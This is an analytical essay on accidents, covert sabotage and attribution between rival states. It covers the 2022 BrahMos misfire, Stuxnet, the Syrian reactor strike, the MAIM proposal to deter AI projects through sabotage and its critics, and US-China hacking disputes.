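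According to the same people, Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back, but held off because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong. No official has confirmed this, but it is consistent with what Pakistan's military spokesman told the press on 10 March, when he called the missile "certainly unarmed" and left it to India to explain what had happened. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) points out that both countries had hotlines and neither used them. Pakistan could have asked India about the missile on the first evening, but chose to hold a press conference instead.

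India's defence ministry answered on 11 March, two days after the launch, with a 75-word statement. The ministry called the incident "deeply regrettable", blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and announced an inquiry. DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) quotes a sentence from the statement that begins "It is learnt that the missile landed in an area of Pakistan." The Indian news site The Wire noted that when the defence minister spoke in parliament four days later, he still did not name the missile, the launch site or the service that had fired it.

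India has never explained the delay. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) suggests that India may not have tracked the missile, in which case officials might have hesitated to describe a flight they could not reconstruct. But they knew at once that a missile had been launched, and a notice of the launch alone would have been worth sending. Politics may also have played a part, because the Indian government had kept its dealings with Pakistan to a minimum since 2019.

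### Why Pakistan held back

Pakistan accepted that the missile was Indian and behaved as though the launch was an accident, but it did not trust India's explanation. Its national security adviser, Moeed Yusuf, wrote that it was "hard to believe anything this Indian government says" and wanted investigators to find out whether the launch had been inadvertent or "something more intentional". Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, printed the foreign ministry's questions, which included why India had spoken only after Pakistan did and whether "rogue elements" had handled the missile. The bases reportedly stayed on alert until the afternoon of 14 March, almost three days after India's statement.

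Pakistan had already decided not to retaliate before India acknowledged the accident. It relied on its own evidence that a single missile with no warhead had killed nobody and hit nothing of military value. The ceasefire was also holding, and Pakistan's army was busy on the Afghan border and India's on the Chinese one. In the notification example, silence after an outage was enough to provoke a strike, but in this case the other evidence outweighed India's silence.

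That evidence was probably incomplete. Pakistan reported that the missile had come from near Sirsa, while Indian officials placed the launch close to Ambala, about 175 kilometres away. The Federation of American Scientists finds India's version more likely, because there is a known BrahMos base near Ambala but not near Sirsa. If India's version is right, Pakistan's radars missed the first part of the flight, and its generals were judging India's intentions from a partial track. Pakistan also published its map of the route, which showed India roughly where Pakistani radars had first detected the missile. A prompt private call from India giving the launch site would have corrected the track without either side publicly exposing its weaknesses.

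USIP argues that an accidental launch like the one in 2022 could have been catastrophic in February 2019. After a suicide bombing in Kashmir that month, India bombed a site in Pakistan, Pakistan struck back and captured an Indian pilot, and India reportedly aimed missiles at targets inside Pakistan. Pakistani commanders would have been expecting Indian missiles, and one appearing on their radar would have confirmed their fears.

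### Agreements that missed the accident

India and Pakistan had several agreements on missiles, aircraft and nuclear accidents, but none clearly required a call that evening. The *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*, which the two governments signed in October 2005, requires notice at least three days before a five-day launch window begins. It covers only surface-to-surface ballistic missiles, which mostly coast along a predictable arc. The BrahMos is a cruise missile, and its engine runs throughout the flight, so it can change course.

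Accounts differ on why the agreement left out cruise missiles. The Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies, a Pakistani think tank, writes that India refused Pakistan's proposal to include them. In 2005, an official at Pakistan's embassy in Washington told Arms Control Today that the limits reflected reservations on both sides. Pakistan had tested its first cruise missile less than two months before the signing. India now has a further reason to resist because, according to the Stimson Center, notifying Pakistan of BrahMos tests would put the missile on a level with ballistic missiles that carry nuclear warheads, while India presents it as a conventional weapon.

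Closing this gap, which critics often mention, would not have helped in March 2022, because nobody can give three days' notice of an accident. Notices under the 2005 agreement also go through foreign ministries and embassies, the sort of route on which Norway's message was lost. In South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell*, O'Donnell therefore proposed adding cruise missiles to the agreement on tests and writing a separate protocol for immediate notice of accidental launches. Only the protocol would have applied to the BrahMos accident.

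India and Pakistan already had a rule requiring notice of accidents with nuclear weapons. Their 2007 *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, borrows heavily from the American-Soviet text of 1971. It requires immediate notice of an accident that could spread radioactive fallout or start a nuclear war, and it names the hotlines to use. But it applies only to accidents "relating to nuclear weapons", and no public evidence indicates that the BrahMos missile can carry one. Pakistani officers watching a radar screen could not have known whether the incoming warhead was nuclear. A duty to notify that depends on the type of weapon therefore leaves out accidents that the other side may mistake for something worse.

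A 1991 agreement on airspace violations came closest. According to Bukhari and Javed's *Under The Shadow Of BrahMos*, it obliges a country that inadvertently violates the other's airspace to investigate promptly and report the results "without delay". Even if this rule covers missiles as well as aircraft, it requires a report of the investigation's results, not notice of the accident itself. India could stay silent while it investigated and still claim to be complying, even as Pakistan's bases remained on alert.

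### India's inquiry and the demand for a joint one

India's defence ministry first blamed a technical malfunction, but officials soon began to speak of human error, and in August 2022 India dismissed three air force officers. The Federation of American Scientists notes that India had a commercial reason to prefer human error as the explanation. In January India had agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, and a customer would worry less about a careless crew than about a faulty missile.

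More detail came out through a court case in March 2024, when the air force told the Delhi High Court that the missile's combat connectors had remained attached to a junction box, which led to the launch. Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024) reports that the inquiry had heard 16 witnesses. An opinion article, The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, adds that the inquiry faulted the convoy commander for not checking the connectors and the combat team for ignoring warnings. This explanation is specific and plausible, but Pakistan received it two years late, through a court case that was not meant to inform it.

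Pakistan had asked for a joint investigation from the start, because the missile had landed on its territory, but India did not agree. *Pakistan rejects India's purported closure of the incident* (2022), a statement by Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, dismissed the internal inquiry as inadequate and complained that India had still not explained its late admission. A joint inquiry would have been more convincing, but it would also have shown Pakistani officers how India stores, moves and arms one of its best missiles. An AI developer would face the same difficulty if a rival government asked to examine the model that had caused an accident. A neutral investigator trusted by both governments could reduce the problem, as the IAEA does for intelligence.

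By March 2024 India and Pakistan had still not agreed on any new rule for cruise missiles, and their hotline procedures were unchanged. The Indian government could treat the BrahMos accident as a single failure that it had dealt with at home, and a new agreement would have looked like a concession to Pakistan's criticism. The accident had damaged a few buildings, whereas Chernobyl, which led to a treaty in five months, had contaminated much of Europe.

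### A strike on Kirana Hills, explained fifteen months later

During a brief conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, reports spread that India had hit Kirana Hills, an area near the Pakistani city of Sargodha with links to Pakistan's nuclear programme. An Indian air marshal said at the time that India had not targeted it. The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak's Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026) reports that Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff during the fighting, gave a fuller account at an event in New Delhi on 25 August 2026. He said India had sent Harops, drones that circle over an area and dive into the target they find, to destroy radars around Sargodha. By his account, one of them found no radar, ran low on fuel and came down on the hills.

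The air marshal's denial was accurate if Chauhan is right, but it left out that an Indian weapon had struck the place. Daily Pakistan's *India denied knowing about Pakistan's Nuclear Facility at Kirana Hills* (2026) notes that Pakistan also stayed quiet for more than a year, perhaps because a complaint would have drawn attention to a sensitive site. This resembles the shared secrecy that Carson found in Korea, and the fighting ended without either government acknowledging the strike.

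The late explanation has not convinced everyone, even in India. IANS's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026) says more cautiously that the drone "may have" hit one of the hills. It quotes a retired Indian general, Dhruv Katoch, who accepted that India had no intention of hitting them but remarked that the strike was very accurate. Pakistan can see where the drone landed, but only India can know what it was searching for when its fuel ran out. If India had sent an explanation during the fighting, Pakistan would have had to take the word of the country that was bombing it.

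## Secret sabotage: Syria, Stuxnet and the threat to AI projects

The drone at Kirana Hills hit a nuclear site by accident, if the Indian account is right. Other states have attacked nuclear programmes on purpose and then kept quiet about it. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. A few years later, software damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, and unnamed officials have attributed it to the United States and Israel. Some strategists now want states to threaten similar attacks on AI projects to deter each other from seeking AI dominance. A threat deters only a rival that knows about it, but the attacks on Syria and Iran may have stayed limited because nobody admitted them.

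### Israel's silence after bombing the Syrian reactor

In early 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert, that showed a nearly finished nuclear reactor of a North Korean design. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American analysts were confident that the building held a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. In July Bush declined and suggested exposing the reactor and using diplomacy, with force in reserve.

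Olmert rejected that plan. Exposing the reactor would have warned the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, to expect an attack, and he could have moved air defences or civilians to the site while diplomats talked. Waiting also carried a risk, because bombing the reactor once it was running could spread radioactive material.

Israeli aircraft destroyed the building shortly after midnight on 6 September. Israel's military censor kept the story out of the Israeli press. Israeli planners expected Assad not to retaliate if nobody humiliated him. Bush later wrote that he had suggested revealing the operation after some time to isolate Syria, but that Olmert wanted total secrecy to avoid forcing Assad to retaliate. Olmert reportedly also told Assad, through the Turkish prime minister, that Israel would not tolerate another reactor, but that it planned no further attack and would not publicise this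 one if Syria didn't.

Assad played down the strike. Syria's state news agency reported that air defences had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped munitions on empty land. On 1 October he told the BBC that the planes had hit an unused military building. Syrian crews demolished what was left of the reactor and put up a new building on the site. His response fits Carson's theory that rivals keep each other's secrets to avoid escalation, but a formal complaint would also have drawn inspectors to a reactor that Syria had been required to declare and had not.

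American newspapers reported within weeks that Israel had hit a nuclear site, and Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, said on television that he had congratulated Olmert. Assad could ignore these reports because neither government confirmed them.

On 24 April 2008, American intelligence officials showed Congress and reporters a video that included photographs of the reactor's interior. Bush said that disclosing the raid earlier would have made Syrian retaliation more likely, and that he now wanted to pressure North Korea and Iran. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and again did not retaliate. Four weeks later, Israel and Syria announced that they were holding indirect peace talks through Turkey.

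The delay made the facts harder to establish. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, complained that the United States had withheld the evidence from his agency. His inspectors visited the site in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium, but Syria had cleared the ruins months earlier. The agency did not conclude until May 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

Assad might not have gone to war even if Israel had announced the strike, because his forces were much weaker than Israel's. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, it announced the attack the next day, and Iraq, which was already fighting Iran, did not retaliate either. Syria's restraint after the strike was made public in April 2008 is also hard to interpret, because seven months had passed, the announcement came from Washington, not Israel, and Assad could keep denying that he had lost anything valuable.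 But Olmert could not know beforehand how Assad would respond, and Israel lost little by staying silent.

Israel officially admitted the raid on 21 March 2018 and released cockpit footage. By then Syria was in a civil war and could hardly retaliate. Israeli ministers presented the admission as a warning to Iran. Israel had therefore kept quiet while an admission might have provoked Syria, and disclosed the raid when it wanted to deter Iran.

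### Stuxnet and the centrifuges that kept failing

Unlike Syria, which knew it had been bombed, Iran did not know for many months that anyone was attacking its enrichment plant at Natanz. Malicious software, later named Stuxnet, was breaking the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The centrifuges were unreliable anyway, and the plant normally replaced up to a tenth of them each year. In late 2009 and early 2010 it took about 1,000 out of service. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, puts the damage at about 11% of the centrifuges that Stuxnet could have affected.

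Officials who knew of the operation told *The New York Times* that the Iranians blamed themselves and dismissed staff. The plant's managers came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people in the halls to report by radio what they saw. *Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025) makes this kind of confusion central to its definition of sabotage. A saboteur works from within to worsen the ordinary friction of any organisation, such as technical faults and quarrels between colleagues. The victim's search for the cause can do as much harm as the original damage, because colleagues start to suspect one another.

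Stuxnet had a modest strategic effect. Iran's total output of enriched uranium rose during the attack, as Rovner and colleagues note. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and kept learning how to run the rest. After years of sanctions and negotiation, it accepted temporary limits on its programme in an interim deal of November 2013 and long-term ones in 2015.

No government chose to reveal the operation. Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz, and in June 2010 a small security company in Belarus found it while examining an Iranian customer's computers. Over the next few months, researchers at private companies in several countries worked out its purpose and published their findings. Iran thus learned much of what had happened from public reports. In November, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad acknowledged that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

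The reports did not name an attacker. In June 2012 *The New York Times*, citing unnamed officials, described in detail a joint American and Israeli programme that began under Bush and expanded under President Barack Obama. According to that account, Obama worried that an American admission would give other countries an excuse for their own cyberattacks. His administration opened a leak investigation, and a retired general, James Cartwright, later pleaded guilty to lying about his contacts with reporters. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially acknowledged the operation.

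In August 2012, an attack wiped data from tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. Starting that September, hackers repeatedly overloaded the websites of large American banks. American officials blamed Iran for both, and in 2016 prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks. Many commentators have described the Aramco and bank attacks as revenge for Stuxnet.

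The newspaper account cannot have started the attacks on the banks, because prosecutors date the first ones to December 2011, six months before it was published. It may have contributed to the much heavier wave in September 2012, but Iran had other grievances by then. Western governments had imposed severe sanctions on its oil and banks, and in April 2012 somebody had wiped computers in its oil industry. A leaked American intelligence memo from 2013 described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. That supports a link to the wider campaign against the nuclear programme, but not specifically to Stuxnet or its disclosure. The group that claimed the bank attacks said it was protesting against an anti-Islamic video.

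If Iran was taking revenge, it waited more than a year after identifying the sabotage, and it used computers instead of missiles. Uncertainty about who was behind the sabotage may have helped restrain Iran, since its leaders never had to answer a president who boasted of the attack. But they may also have lacked a better option.

### The proposal to deter AI projects with sabotage

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

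Their argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. A state that alone controlled it might invent weapons that overwhelmed its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear forces. If the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore disable the project before either could happen, and a government that expected this would have less reason to start one.

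The threatened responses escalate in steps. States first spy on a rival's project to learn how far it has got. If it looks dangerous, they can covertly sabotage it, for instance by degrading the training of a model. The next steps are open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. As MIRI explains, escalating gradually gives the rival chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough.

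Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make this ladder clear in advance. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the proponents write that deterrence can work only if the United States makes clear its position on destabilising rival projects.

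Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while a state practising MAIM would act before its rival had attacked anybody. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They reject the charge that such threats are aggressive, because they see the state that bids for total dominance as the aggressor and sabotage as self-defence.

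### A public threat and a deniable attack

Publicizing the escalation ladder makes its lower steps harder to use. A government that has announced it will covertly sabotage certain projects becomes the main suspect when one of them fails. The target's leaders then find it harder to pretend, as Assad did, that nothing important has happened, because their own citizens have heard the threat and will ask whether the rival has carried it out.

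A vague threat would preserve more deniability but deter less. Hendrycks and Khoja think vagueness can work. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the line is. But everyone would recognise a collapsed power grid as a disaster, whereas a government might cross a vague line about AI research without knowing it. A nuclear response would also be impossible to deny, so the generals' threat does not require the United States to announce something and hide it at the same time, as a threat of secret sabotage would.

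Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if talks fail, a state can use an early act of sabotage to signal that its rival has crossed a line. The rival would have to notice the sabotage, recognise it as deliberate and connect it with the activity the saboteur wants stopped. While Stuxnet worked as intended, none of these conditions was met. Engineers at Natanz blamed faulty parts and their colleagues, so officials in Tehran could not have recognised the broken centrifuges as a request to negotiate. Similarly, an AI developer who thinks a bug spoiled a training run will fix the bug and start again.

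Rovner and colleagues distinguish clandestine operations, in which the victim sees nothing wrong, from covert ones, in which the victim sees the damage but cannot prove who did it. Sabotage usually begins as a clandestine intrusion and becomes covert once things start to break. Some saboteurs want the victim to guess who did it, so that they can show they are able to get into a rival's systems while still denying it in public. In September 2024 thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah exploded, and the following February Netanyahu gave President Donald Trump a golden pager. Israel had less reason to be discreet about that operation than about the one in Syria in 2007, because it was already at war with Hezbollah.

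A victim may also prefer to leave the saboteur some deniability. It can then rebuild its defences and study the intruder's methods quietly, and its leaders avoid public pressure to strike back. Staying quiet is harder for a private AI company, which may owe its investors an explanation for a lost model.

A private message is probably the best way to make the threat while preserving deniability. The saboteur would tell the rival government what it had done, why, and what would make it stop, without saying anything in public. Olmert reportedly did this in 2007, but his message was easier to send because Assad already knew whose planes had come. A saboteur that had secretly damaged a training run would be alerting the victim to search its systems and giving it a confession it could publish. Khrushchev's use of the captured U-2 pilot shows how tempting it is to publish such proof.

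Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not need attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason not to begin a project, whoever the saboteur is. This is right as far as the project's chances of success are concerned. But a state that wants to negotiate does need attribution, because a victim that does not know who attacked it cannot tell whose demands to meet. The victim may also blame the wrong country.

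### Malfunction or sabotage

AI development involves frequent faults that a nervous government could mistake for sabotage. Meta reported that when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Hardware problems caused most of the interruptions.

Announcing a threat of sabotage changes how engineers interpret such faults. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory has 400 serious faults a year and its security staff believe a rival caused four of them. A certain pattern of damage appears in half of all sabotage but in only 2% of accidents. About ten faults a year will show the pattern, two of them from sabotage, so staff who see it are about 20% sure it was sabotage.

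Then the rival announces that it will covertly sabotage projects like this one. The staff now assume that 40 of the 400 faults are sabotage. They would expect 27 faults to show the pattern, 20 of them caused by sabotage, so the same evidence now makes them 74% sure. If the government retaliates whenever it is more than 60% sure, an ordinary fault that it would have ignored the year before can now start a conflict, even if the rival has not touched the laboratory.

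A victim that mistakes sabotage for a malfunction stays calm but learns nothing, so the saboteur may conclude that it must strike harder. The opposite mistake may lead the victim to punish an innocent state, which will see the punishment as an unprovoked attack. Measures that make the first mistake less likely, such as announcing the threat or telling investigators to suspect foul play, tend to make the second more likely. Better forensic evidence can reduce both.

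People have long confused accidents with plots. Rovner and colleagues describe a petty criminal who attacked British naval dockyards during the American War of Independence, wrongly believing that American leaders fully backed him. British officers were convinced that they faced a much larger and better-directed gang. Leaders can also find the mistake convenient. After a train derailment killed about 150 people in India in 2016, the prime minister spoke of a conspiracy directed from Pakistan. Forensic tests later ruled out explosives as the cause of the broken track, and investigators filed no charges. A government whose expensive AI project had failed would have a similar reason to blame a foreign enemy.

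Faults mistaken for sabotage also weaken the assurance that every deterrent threat must contain. Lonergan (2025) explains in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that the target must believe it will escape punishment if it complies. Suppose a state gives up a dangerous project under threat, but its remaining data centres continue to have ordinary breakdowns. It may conclude that the sabotage never stopped and that complying achieved nothing. The rival could deny involvement, but its denial would be weak evidence because it would also deny real sabotage.

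A saboteur could make its denials more credible by privately claiming every attack it carried out. Unclaimed faults would then look more like accidents. This would require a reliable private channel and a long record of honesty, and a state that threatens secret attacks would struggle to build either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists how to design emergency channels and ways to de-escalate among the open questions about a world of mutual sabotage threats.

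### Knowing when a rival has gone too far

A state has to decide that a rival's AI project is dangerous before sabotaging it. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. MIRI objects that this line comes very late. A state would have to notice the recursion and stop it before it produced a decisive advantage. The rival could also approach the line gradually, with AI doing a little more of the research each month, so that no single step would seem to justify an attack.

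MIRI also finds the argument circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state needs inspections to detect violations, and it can hardly threaten to punish violations it can't detect. It could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as targets unrelated to AI, but that would look like blackmail, and the threatened state would have strong reasons to resist.

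*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes how states could misjudge a rival's AI progress. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is close to a breakthrough and sabotage what was actually a national cloud computing service. Or it might count chips carefully and miss a new algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American officials and developers with a strong model that had needed far less computing power than its American competitors.

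Both governments would know that observation is unreliable, which adds to the danger. Even a government that was not close to success might attack first, for fear that its rival thought it was and would attack. Spying to reduce the uncertainty can also cause trouble, because an agent sent to measure a rival's progress could steal the research too, and a rival that catches the agent cannot tell which was the purpose.

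Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would be dangerous in a race for superintelligence with or without MAIM. They add that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act. If it is faster, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier line. In their view, states will not accept inspections without a strong reason, and the threat of sabotage provides one.

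The first of these points is fair. States would spy on each other's AI projects and fear surprises even if nobody had coined the term MAIM. But a public doctrine of pre-emption gives each observer a standing reason to act on doubtful evidence and each developer a reason to hide. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy that the United States could adopt instead. The United States would threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, protect its projects and deliberately make it hard for China to judge their state. MAIM, by contrast, depends on China being able to judge it. Wildeford and Delaney call their alternative risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed lines.

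Barnett and Scher also argue that companies would have to protect their models well enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing them, yet leave them exposed enough for a rival government to watch and sabotage. No company would willingly aim for that level of security, and a government that ordered one to do so would have trouble explaining why to the public.

Lonergan doubts that states can deter the development of a technology whose military value nobody can yet describe. She thinks they have a better chance of deterring particular uses of AI in specific situations, just as great powers have sometimes deterred specific cyberattacks but failed to stop hacking in general. Even then, states would struggle to show how they could punish a rival, because they have strong incentives to keep their AI capabilities secret. Threats of sabotage face the same difficulty, because a state that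 demonstrates how it could disable a rival's project shows the rival what to repair.

### Delay, retaliation and the limits of secrecy

Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. A developer that loses a training run can return to an earlier saved version. MIRI's essay describes tabletop exercises in which teams playing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides still made progress, but more slowly, and the essay reports no case in which sabotage of any kind halted development altogether. These exercises are few and reflect the players' assumptions, but Iran's experience with Stuxnet also suggests that sabotage slows a program without stopping it.

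Secrecy limits how much damage a saboteur can do. According to Rovner and colleagues, an operation large enough to matter strategically runs a high risk of discovery, while one small enough to stay hidden will probably achieve little. Sabotage is also harder in a crisis, when defenders are alert. The covert steps of the MAIM ladder may therefore do little harm to a rival's project, and any step that could end the project would be impossible to deny.

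Those higher steps might start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering an attack on an American data centre would have to weigh the risk of American dominance in some years' time against the risk of nuclear war within days. Washington knows this and might dismiss a Chinese threat to attack as a bluff. Governments still regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage, so they would probably blame the attacker.

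Better security could make the problem worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper otherwise sympathetic to deterrence, warns that if developers learn to resist hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack will remain. A state that feared a rival's project would then have no option between a complaint and an act of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a project. A state that insists on racing would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods might steer it towards safer ones. If it hardens its sites and refuses to talk, it will confirm its intentions to its rivals. A defender of the proposal commented under Wildeford and Delaney's article that stealing a model's weights is arguably a form of maiming, since it narrows the gap between two states without destroying anything.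 A victim would probably tolerate theft more easily than a ruined data centre, though it might not realise that the theft was meant as a message.

Tight security around AI models and data centres is weak evidence of hostile intent, and treating it as proof would punish states for being cautious. A company that protects its models from criminals looks much like one preparing to race in secret, and a government that fears sabotage will protect its data centres whatever it intends to do with them.

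### Pledges and backups in place of threats

Researchers at RAND have developed the main alternative. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr responded to the original proposal within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (March 2025). They predicted that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so neither gained by striking first. MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to strike first. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would justify an attack. He sees no sign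 so far that American or Chinese leaders expect such a moment.

Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. They would also improve their intelligence about AI risks and keep investing so that neither fell far behind. Above all, they would make their AI industries and societies harder to disrupt, for example by dispersing data centres and keeping spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by his colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

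The disagreement depends largely on how fast AI advances. If one state could gain a decisive lead in a few weeks, a rival that promised restraint would be accepting defeat, and Hendrycks and Khoja would have the stronger case. If the lead took years to build, the rival would have time to catch up or negotiate, and a pre-emptive attack would be reckless. Governments may have to choose a policy before they know how fast the change will be, and Mazarr concedes that leaders who expect a sudden shift might act on that belief even if it is wrong.

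A promise not to sabotage would be hard to verify, because a secret attack would still look like a fault. But unlike a public threat, it would not lead engineers to suspect sabotage whenever something breaks. In the laboratory example, the staff would have less reason to raise their estimate of hostile faults from four a year to forty.

Spare capacity would help whether or not anyone kept the promise. A laboratory that can restore its model from a protected copy and resume work elsewhere loses days instead of months. Its government can then wait for the investigators' findings and ask the suspected state for an explanation before accusing anyone. Iran took many months to learn why its centrifuges were failing. A government that believed its only advanced AI project was failing, and that a rival was about to finish its own, would probably not wait that long.

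## Hacking accusations between the United States and China, 2014 to 2025

Few acts of sabotage as elaborate as Stuxnet have become public, but the United States and China have accused each other of hacking for more than a decade. Over sixteen months in 2014 and 2015, the Obama administration charged Chinese military officers with stealing from companies, declined to formally accuse Beijing of stealing government records, and used the threat of sanctions to obtain a promise from President Xi Jinping.

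### Five officers charged in Pennsylvania

The first detailed public accusation came from the security firm Mandiant, whose February 2013 report, known as APT1, traced years of corporate theft to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. According to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, China's foreign ministry called the accusation unfounded, while the heads of the intelligence committees in Congress confirmed it. American officials could now discuss the thefts without revealing what their own agencies knew. President Obama prepared to raise the matter with Xi in June 2013, but newspapers had just begun publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). FireEye thinks the revelations about American spying weakened Obama's position.

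On 19 May 2014 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against five officers of the Chinese military's Unit 61398. The department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists six victims in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. American prosecutors had never before charged known state hackers. At the press conference, the FBI's Robert Anderson said that diplomacy and public exposure had failed to stop the thefts (Anderson (2014), in *Combating State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage*). The officers were in China, so a trial was unlikely, but an indictment carries more weight than a press statement because prosecutors must be ready to prove it in court.

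China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs protested at once. In *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), a ministry spokesman said that the United States had fabricated the facts and was itself spying on foreign leaders and companies. He also announced that China was suspending the China-US Cyber Working Group, where the two governments discussed hacking. The public accusation therefore closed a private channel for such complaints, and the two governments did not agree on a replacement until September 2015.

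In the summer of 2014, Canada arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman whom American prosecutors accused of stealing military aircraft designs. China then detained Julia and Kevin Garratt, a Canadian couple who ran a café near the North Korean border, and accused them of spying. The China Project's *A Chinese spy and the Canadians arrested for spying in Dandong*, which summarises an investigation by *Wired* magazine, describes the charges against the couple as retribution.

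### Official silence about stolen personnel records

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers had taken records on more than 22 million people, including the files of applicants for security clearances. The director of national intelligence, James Clapper, called China the leading suspect, but the administration decided not to formally accuse it. SBS's *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game in espionage*, a reprinted *Washington Post* article, quotes several officials on why.

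One reason was the risk to sources and methods. The proof probably included intercepted communications of foreign officials, and the White House did not think an accusation was worth losing that access. Another reason was that the United States did the same thing. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said he would have stolen such records "in a heartbeat". Charging Chinese intelligence officers might also lead China to charge American ones.

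The administration was also negotiating with Beijing, and the Daily Beast reported that the White House did not want to offend China during the sensitive talks. Washington wanted China to accept in those talks that governments may spy on each other but must not steal from foreign companies to help their own. Silence suited that position, because punishing China for taking government files would have undermined the distinction.

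The response to the attack on Sony Pictures in late 2014 shows what kind of hacking the Obama administration was willing to punish. Obama quickly blamed North Korea and tightened sanctions, and officials justified the response by pointing out that the hackers had destroyed data and tried to stop the release of a film.

Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, warned that silence over the personnel records would encourage more theft. During the Cold War a captured spy could face prison or expulsion, whereas a hacker working from China risked nothing. As a compromise, a senior official suggested that the United States impose sanctions for another stated reason and privately tell Beijing that the theft was also a reason. Beijing would have understood why it was being punished, but other governments would not have learned that the United States punishes such thefts.

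Because the United States had never formally accused the Chinese government of the theft, Beijing could offer an innocent explanation, and American officials did not have to contradict it. In December 2015 China's state news agency reported that investigators had found criminals, not the state, responsible. American officials had little reason to believe this.

### The sanctions threat and the promise of September 2015

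In April 2015, Obama signed an order that let him freeze the property of people and companies involved in serious cyberattacks or the theft of trade secrets. At the end of August, *The Washington Post* reported that his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese firms. According to CIO's *U.S. readies sanctions against China for cyber-spying* (2015), the planned sanctions covered commercial theft but not the theft of the personnel records.

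The administration also made the threat privately. Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, visited China in late August and warned that the United States would sanction at least 25 Chinese companies if Beijing did not take the problem more seriously. *U.S. threat of sanctions against Chinese firms leads to cybersecurity agreement* (2015) attributes this account to unnamed American and Chinese sources. Sanctions would have spoiled Xi's first state visit to Washington, which was due a month later.

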